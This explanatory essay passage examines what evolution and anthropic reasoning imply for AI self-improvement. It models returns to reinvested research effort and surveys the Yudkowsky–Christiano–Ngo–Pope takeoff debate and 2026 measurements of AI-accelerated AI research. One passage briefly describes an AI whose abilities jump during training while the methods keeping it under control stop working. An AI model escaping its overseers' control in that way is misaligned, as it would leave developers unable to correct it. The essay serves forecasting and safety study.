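Some of the luck needed to evolve intelligence may not involve any waiting. Hanson's *Life Without Hard Steps?* distinguishes steps that life can keep attempting from "try-once" steps, in which a system settles permanently into one state that may be the wrong one. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a planet where the first nervous system to evolve can't be scaled up. Animals with this design might fill every niche and prevent a better design from evolving. On planets that happened to get a good design first, intelligence would arrive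 no later than if the good design had been certain. The short hominin interval is therefore no evidence against such luck, although most of it would have come long before the hominins.

### Whether evolution was waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. Carter had found it hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been delayed. Mills and colleagues propose that Earth was unsuitable for most of its history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history had passed. Complex cells and animals also need oxygen, though much less. Each step could therefore have been likely once conditions allowed it.

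If these steps were likely, we might expect them to have happened more than once. Mills and colleagues reply that the first lineage to take a step may have prevented others from following, or that other lineages may have taken it and died out without a trace. The ancestor of plants and most algae gained photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same about 100 million years ago, though biologists long treated the first event as unique. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out early in Earth's history, nobody would know about them.

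Hanson grants that any one of the steps might have waited for the right conditions. He objects that this doesn't explain why the steps are evenly spaced, or why the typical gap is about as long as the time Earth has left. It also makes it harder to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they suggest testing the two views by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres on other planets. If they are right, such atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

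The dispute matters less for hominins than for the rest of life's history. Oxygen levels had been high enough for hundreds of millions of years before *Australopithecus*, so they can't explain why brains grew when they did. The hominin record needs little or no correction for luck if Mills and colleagues are right that human-level intelligence was likely, and it probably includes at most one hard step if Carter is right.

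### How to reason from one's own existence

These conclusions also depend on what, if anything, people should infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules for this inference. In their example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if tails. The people know the setup but can't see how many others there are.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers in some group, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Everyone in the example finds that they exist whichever way the coin fell, so they should consider heads and tails equally likely. By the same reasoning, our existence provides no evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve, so we have to rely on timing and on other species. Carter reasons this way, and his later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*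 (2007) treats us as a random sample of comparable observers throughout the universe.

The *self-indication assumption* adds that people should favour possibilities in which more observers like them exist. Tails is then 100 times as likely as heads. If intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, the assumption multiplies the odds in favour of the first possibility by about 10^1000, enough to overwhelm almost any contrary evidence. But it counts only observers who would see what we see, and we arrived late and see no aliens, so it does not imply that intelligence evolves quickly everywhere.

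Many people are suspicious of such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The self-indication assumption also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that we live in one. Philosophers have not settled which rule is right. The self-indication assumption would make hidden luck a minor concern, so the self-sampling assumption is the harder test for Yudkowsky's argument.

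### What the correction does to the estimate of returns

Yudkowsky accepts that selection effects could hide a very hard step, but this hardly changes his view of an intelligence explosion. He places any such step before our ancestors reached the level of a mouse, and he argues that a step that was hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers. The first reason is too strong, because the timing also allows one hard step among the hominins.

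How that step affects the estimate depends on when it happened. If it happened before *Australopithecus*, both of Yudkowsky's intervals came afterwards, and neither needs correcting. If it happened between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, the second interval was short only because of luck, and the same step might take billions of years on a typical planet. His comparison would then be worthless as evidence that the second step was no harder than the first.

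Even so, one hard step differs from steadily diminishing returns, because ordinary progress would be possible on both sides of it. Selection effects are therefore a better reason to suspect a rare threshold, perhaps language, than to suspect that a steep decline in returns is hidden in the whole record of brain growth.

They also leave completely open how difficult it is to go beyond human intelligence, because our existence guarantees only that our ancestors got past every step needed to produce us.

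## What evolution can and cannot show about self-improving AI

Natural selection did not get better at designing brains as brains improved. Mutations in *Homo sapiens* come from the same kinds of copying error as those in *Australopithecus*, and they spread in the same slow way. By contrast, each improvement to an AI that does AI research could also make it a better researcher. The evolutionary record can show at most how hard the next improvement was to find. Whether AI progress runs away also depends on how much more effort a better mind can put into the search.

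Yudkowsky points out that farming, science and computers all brought compound growth, even though nobody could use the gains to enlarge their brain, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so he expects its progress to be much faster than ours has been.

### A model of reinvestment

Let *I* be a mind's capability on some scale, and suppose each unit of effort spent improving it adds *I*^(−*b*). The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvement gets harder. If *b* is 0, every unit of effort adds the same amount. If *b* is 0.5, a mind four times as capable gains half as much from each unit, and if *b* is −0.5, it gains twice as much.

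With constant effort from outside, as in the simple version of Yudkowsky's argument, the gain per year is proportional to *I*^(−*b*). For any *b* above −1, solving this equation gives:

***I* grows as *t*^(1 / (1 + *b*))**

Capability then grows as *t*^(2/3) if *b* is 0.5, in a straight line if *b* is 0, and as *t*² if *b* is −0.5.

Now suppose that the mind supplies the effort itself, and that this effort grows as *I*^*a*. If *a* is 1, a mind that is twice as capable does twice as much research. The two effects combine:

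**gain per year = *I*^*a* × *I*^(−*b*) = *I*^(*a* − *b*)**

If *a* − *b* is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If it is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that capability becomes infinite within a finite time. In the table, capability starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year, and *a* is set to 1 for the reinvesting mind.

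| *b* | Constant effort: capability after 10 years | Reinvested effort: capability after *t* years | Reinvested effort: years taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 0 | 11 | e^*t* | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 36 | 1 / (1 − *t*/2)² | 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 |

When *b* is −0.5, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. In practice, growth would continue until something the model leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, stopped it. When *b* is 0.5, returns diminish and each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, but capability still grows 36-fold in ten years. In this model, moderately diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion but still allow fast progress.

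The fizzle that Yudkowsky describes requires a much steeper decline in returns to effort. If capability, *I*, is the logarithm of total effort spent, each extra point multiplies the total effort required by 2.7, and the gain per unit of effort is e^(−*I*). A mind that reinvests effort in proportion to its capability then gains 0.37 points a year at a capability of 1, but less than 0.0005 at a capability of 10.

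The value of *b* also depends on the scale. Suppose returns are constant and we square every score. On the new scale, *b* falls from 0 to −0.5, so returns appear to increase, and *a* falls from 1 to 0.5. The forecast stays the same because *a* − *b* is still 1. But someone who estimated *b* from brain volumes and *a* from the output of AI researchers would be mixing two scales, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other.

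The model also leaves out the delay between an improvement and its use. Yudkowsky illustrates the effect of delay with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the total doubled every two minutes, which was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same average on their own, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that can rewrite its own software overnight could likewise progress much faster than one that has to wait years for a new chip factory, even if both get the same return from each round of improvement.

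### What the hominin record can say about *a* and *b*

Capability in the model is (1 + *t*/2)² after *t* years under either increasing returns (*b* = −0.5) with constant effort or diminishing returns (*b* = 0.5) with reinvestment. No one could tell from the curve alone which process had produced it.

The hominin record has the same problem. On Gingerich's line, brain volume grew by 52% every million years. Suppose, for illustration, that capability is proportional to volume and that selection for capability grew as *I*^*c*. The constant percentage rate then means that *c* − *b* is 1, but we can't work out *c* and *b* separately from the skulls.

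| How selection changed | *c* | *b* | A reinvesting AI with *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | −1 | infinite capability in a finite time |
| In proportion to capability | 1 | 0 | exponential growth |
| Faster than capability | 1.5 | 0.5 | each doubling takes longer |

If selection on brains was constant, the record is excellent evidence for an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky thinks selection almost certainly rose. In his extreme case, selection became a thousand times as strong while brain volume grew by about half. That would put *b* above 10, and reinvestment would make almost no difference. Nobody has measured selection on early hominins well enough to choose between these values of *b*.

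A feedback loop among hominins could have lowered *b*, if better brains made further improvements more valuable, or raised *c*, if better brains strengthened selection for intelligence. Either change could have produced an acceleration in the fossil record.

None of this is evidence about *a* for an AI, which depends on how well the AI does research, how many copies its operators can run, and what else the research needs. Suppose progress depends equally on research labour and on experiments, and the computing power for experiments is fixed. Total effort then grows as the square root of labour, so doubling the labour raises effort by only 41%. If labour is proportional to capability, *a* is 0.5 instead of 1, and the capability of an AI with constant returns would no longer grow exponentially.

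The record can't show who would benefit from the loop either. Hominins pulled away from chimpanzees partly because their useful mutations never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Knowledge spreads more easily than mutations do. Yudkowsky attributes China's faster growth in 2013, about 8% a year compared with Australia's 3%, to its ability to cheaply import what others had learned. If AI companies can copy one another's improvements, the whole industry might accelerate without any AI getting far ahead, but if each AI's design is too different or too secret to copy, the leader might pull away as hominins did.

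### Whether engineers face the same difficulty as evolution

Even if we knew *b* for hominins, engineers might face a different curve. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find each stage no harder than evolution did, because they can plan ahead. Evolution has a head start of hundreds of millions of years, but it is inefficient. To illustrate this, he asks readers to imagine that every 2% improvement to car engines since the Model T had taken a thousand generations to adopt, with only a 4% chance of being adopted.

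He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. Humans share the vast majority of their neural architecture with chimpanzees, so he compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake, and argues that someone who has baked the cake should not need as long again to ice it.

However, a limit on how hard each step can be doesn't determine how fast the difficulty rises. Suppose each of seven steps took evolution 100 units of effort, while engineers need 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 units. Engineers need less effort than evolution at every step, yet their returns halve each time. Only the eighth step, at 128 units, would break Yudkowsky's rule. The larger the engineers' initial advantage, the longer their returns could fall without breaking it.

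Yudkowsky's objection to assuming irregularities without evidence works against his 80-and-90-year world, in which engineers lose most of their advantage at one particular point. It works less well against a steady decline, which we would expect if engineers make the easiest improvements first.

Engineers may also skip the stages that evolution went through. In a footnote, Yudkowsky says that if the 80-and-90-year history came true, he would conclude that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* by some method that didn't generalise, as they had already done with chess programs. In 2021 he described the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing system MuZero in similar terms. They could handle a wider range of text problems and Atari games than a chimpanzee could, but he thought neither was as smart or as deeply general as one. Such systems are hard to match to a particular step in hominin evolution,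 so the difficulty of that step for evolution is of little use in predicting what the next advance will take.

### Whether selection favoured useful intelligence

Paul Christiano objected to the comparison on different grounds in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argued that AI would transform the world gradually, by which he meant that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, so the dispute was over whether change would be fast or extremely fast.

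The rise of humans seems to count against a gradual transformation, because humans became vastly more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. A simple change might therefore have made them much better at all three, even though selection had not favoured it. Once these skills began to matter for survival, they could improve very quickly.

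Suppose, for example, that technological ability is the product of two traits. Selection slowly raises the first trait from 1 to 10, while the second stays at 1 because it doesn't help anyone survive. Technological ability therefore also rises slowly from 1 to 10. Selection then begins to favour the second trait, which is easy to improve and soon reaches 10 too, so technological ability jumps to 100. A breeder who had selected for technological ability from the start would have improved both traits together and seen no jump.

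Christiano expects AI developers to be like this breeder, since they try to make AI useful at every stage. If he is right, the sudden rise of humans is weak evidence that intelligence has increasing returns. The slow progress before it would be equally weak evidence that useful intelligence is hard to build, because evolution was selecting for something else.

He also argued that the plausibility of this explanation limits how much anyone should learn from the human case. Someone might think there is a 20% chance that intelligence by its nature advances in jumps, and that if it doesn't, there is still a 25% chance that changing selection would produce a jump like ours. The jump is then at most four times as likely if intelligence advances in jumps by nature as if it doesn't, so observing it should raise the 20% to no more than 50%.

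### Whether AI developers could miss something too

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo split Christiano's argument into two claims. One is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. Ngo gave this a 50% probability, partly because he could imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills. A reason to doubt the claim is that helping others has evolved in many species despite the risk of being exploited, often starting among relatives, and early forms of culture could have spread the same way if they had been so useful.

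Ngo gave a 30% chance to the other claim, that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. Christiano's argument depends on both claims, so it would have a 15% chance of being right if they were independent. Ngo says such claims are very hard to define precisely, so these numbers are only a rough guide to where his doubts lie.

Most of Ngo's doubts concern the developers. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*, but decades later neural networks became the basis of modern AI. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

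Christiano could answer that overlooked ideas rarely cause sudden jumps in other technologies. Ngo replies that AI depends on computing power, which keeps growing while an idea goes unnoticed. If an insight doubles whatever the hardware can achieve, finding it late makes the jump larger, because it adds 10 points to a system that scores 10 but 1,000 points to one that scores 1,000. If more computing power can instead substitute for the insight, its growth would smooth out the jump.

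Developers also leave a neural network's details to an automatic process, which adjusts the network until it does well on a training task they choose. If they can only train on tasks that are easy to score, the network may lack an important skill that nobody knew how to reward. AI training would then have the same weakness that Christiano attributes to evolution. This is a good reason to doubt that AI progress will be smooth, though it gives no estimate of *b*.

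### Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano

In a written discussion of *Takeoff Speeds* with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that evolution had not selected chimpanzees or humans for general usefulness, so AI might follow a somewhat different curve. But he objected to treating smooth progress as the default whenever the evolutionary evidence is open to doubt. He thought Christiano had shown only that AI could differ from evolution, and had not worked out what curve would produce both the human jump and smooth progress in AI.

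Yudkowsky's positive argument starts from the limited number of genes that natural selection can add in a few million years. Selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people. People later used the same kind of brain to build nuclear power plants, which require physics, chemistry and metallurgy that our ancestors never needed. He concludes that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design can open up many new fields at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar addition.

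This is good evidence that a small genetic change can eventually have enormous effects. It is weaker evidence about individual minds, since much of the effect may have come from the knowledge people accumulated afterwards. Yudkowsky accepts that building a nuclear plant also took new ways of thinking that did not require new brains.

He also rejects the idea that a slightly worse AI must have only a slightly smaller effect. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, contained few new techniques but broke the trend in performance. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, yet they have not got 10% of the way to the Moon.

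His 2013 argument relied on hominin brains having improved at a steady or slightly rising pace, whereas his 2021 argument relied on humans having suddenly become far more useful than chimpanzees. Both can be true if brains improved steadily until they crossed a threshold. In that case, the steady growth before the threshold would not have helped anyone predict what happened after it, and the same could be true of a steady trend in AI.

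### Learning that is lost at death

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope went further than Christiano and argued that human evolution should not influence forecasts of AI progress. He was responding to the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly expand across many fields during training, as human abilities did, while the methods that kept it under control stopped working.

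In Pope's account, what other animals learn dies with them, but humans rose suddenly when culture began to preserve some of what each generation learned. Knowledge could then accumulate much faster than genes could change.

Pope uses deliberately rough figures to estimate how much faster culture moves than evolution. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn outlasts them, culture still moves about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. This treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection, which nobody can check. But the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were considerably wrong.

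AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result. OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, so it did not need millions of full-sized attempts. Pope therefore sees no large amount of wasted learning that a small change could suddenly make available.

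Pope's argument is strongest against expecting a jump of the same size for the same reason, but it doesn't rule out something similar. If an AI works out how to do a task and its operators then discard what it learned, it is partly in the position of the animals in Pope's argument, whose learning is mostly lost when they die. Letting the AI keep what it learns and share it with other copies could speed up progress, though there is no reason to expect a factor of 100,000.

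Pope also accepts that AI could advance very quickly by other means. AI systems might take over AI research, and progress could speed up sharply once they contribute more than people do. They might also gather their own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study in advance. His argument therefore doesn't count against the reinvestment loop, but it does mean that evidence about the loop has to come from AI.

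### Looking for the loop in AI research

Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research organisation Forethought, divides the loop into three links in *Updates from METR report* (2026): how much research labour more capable AI provides, how much that labour adds to total research effort, and how much the added effort improves AI. The first two links together determine *a* in the model above, and the third determines *b*.

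METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated AI self-improvement at the company Anthropic in 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI doing research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and adds that METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. The public version of METR's findings omits most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative.

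Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, estimates how much extra labour the doubling required. Computing power for training did not grow faster, so progress in algorithms had to speed up by two to three times. If algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, labour had to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace takes increasing amounts of labour. Anthropic's staff informally put the increase at about twelve times.

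The speed-up may have had another cause. A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. That speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures, but found none on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to write working code.

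Growing computing power can also make the returns on research look better than they are, much as an unnoticed increase in selection can inflate the apparent returns in hominin evolution. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Crediting the whole fourfold gain to research would overlook the contribution of larger computers. Davidson thinks this error is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do. He considers the METR findings evidence for accelerating progress, but says it "could still go either way".

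OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the first link more directly, by tracking how much coding agents speed up AI research. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Even if research consisted only of two-to-four-hour tasks and agents did 46% of them instantly, people would still have to do the rest, so research would go less than twice as fast. But repeating such tests on each new model would show how much more research AI can do as it improves. Fossils can't provide comparable evidence, because no hominin used its intelligence to design its descendants' brains.

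OpenAI's chief scientist also published a record of how well the company's models predict unseen code after their first stage of training (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error across 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Reinvestment might explain this, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI was applying two years of delayed human research while catching up on computing power. Like brain volume, the measure is incomplete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities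 for pacing the frontier*, confirms that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability show no such break. AI development can be recorded in more detail than hominin evolution, however, because companies can track the human labour, AI labour and computing power behind each improvement. With enough of these records, researchers could estimate *a* and *b* separately.
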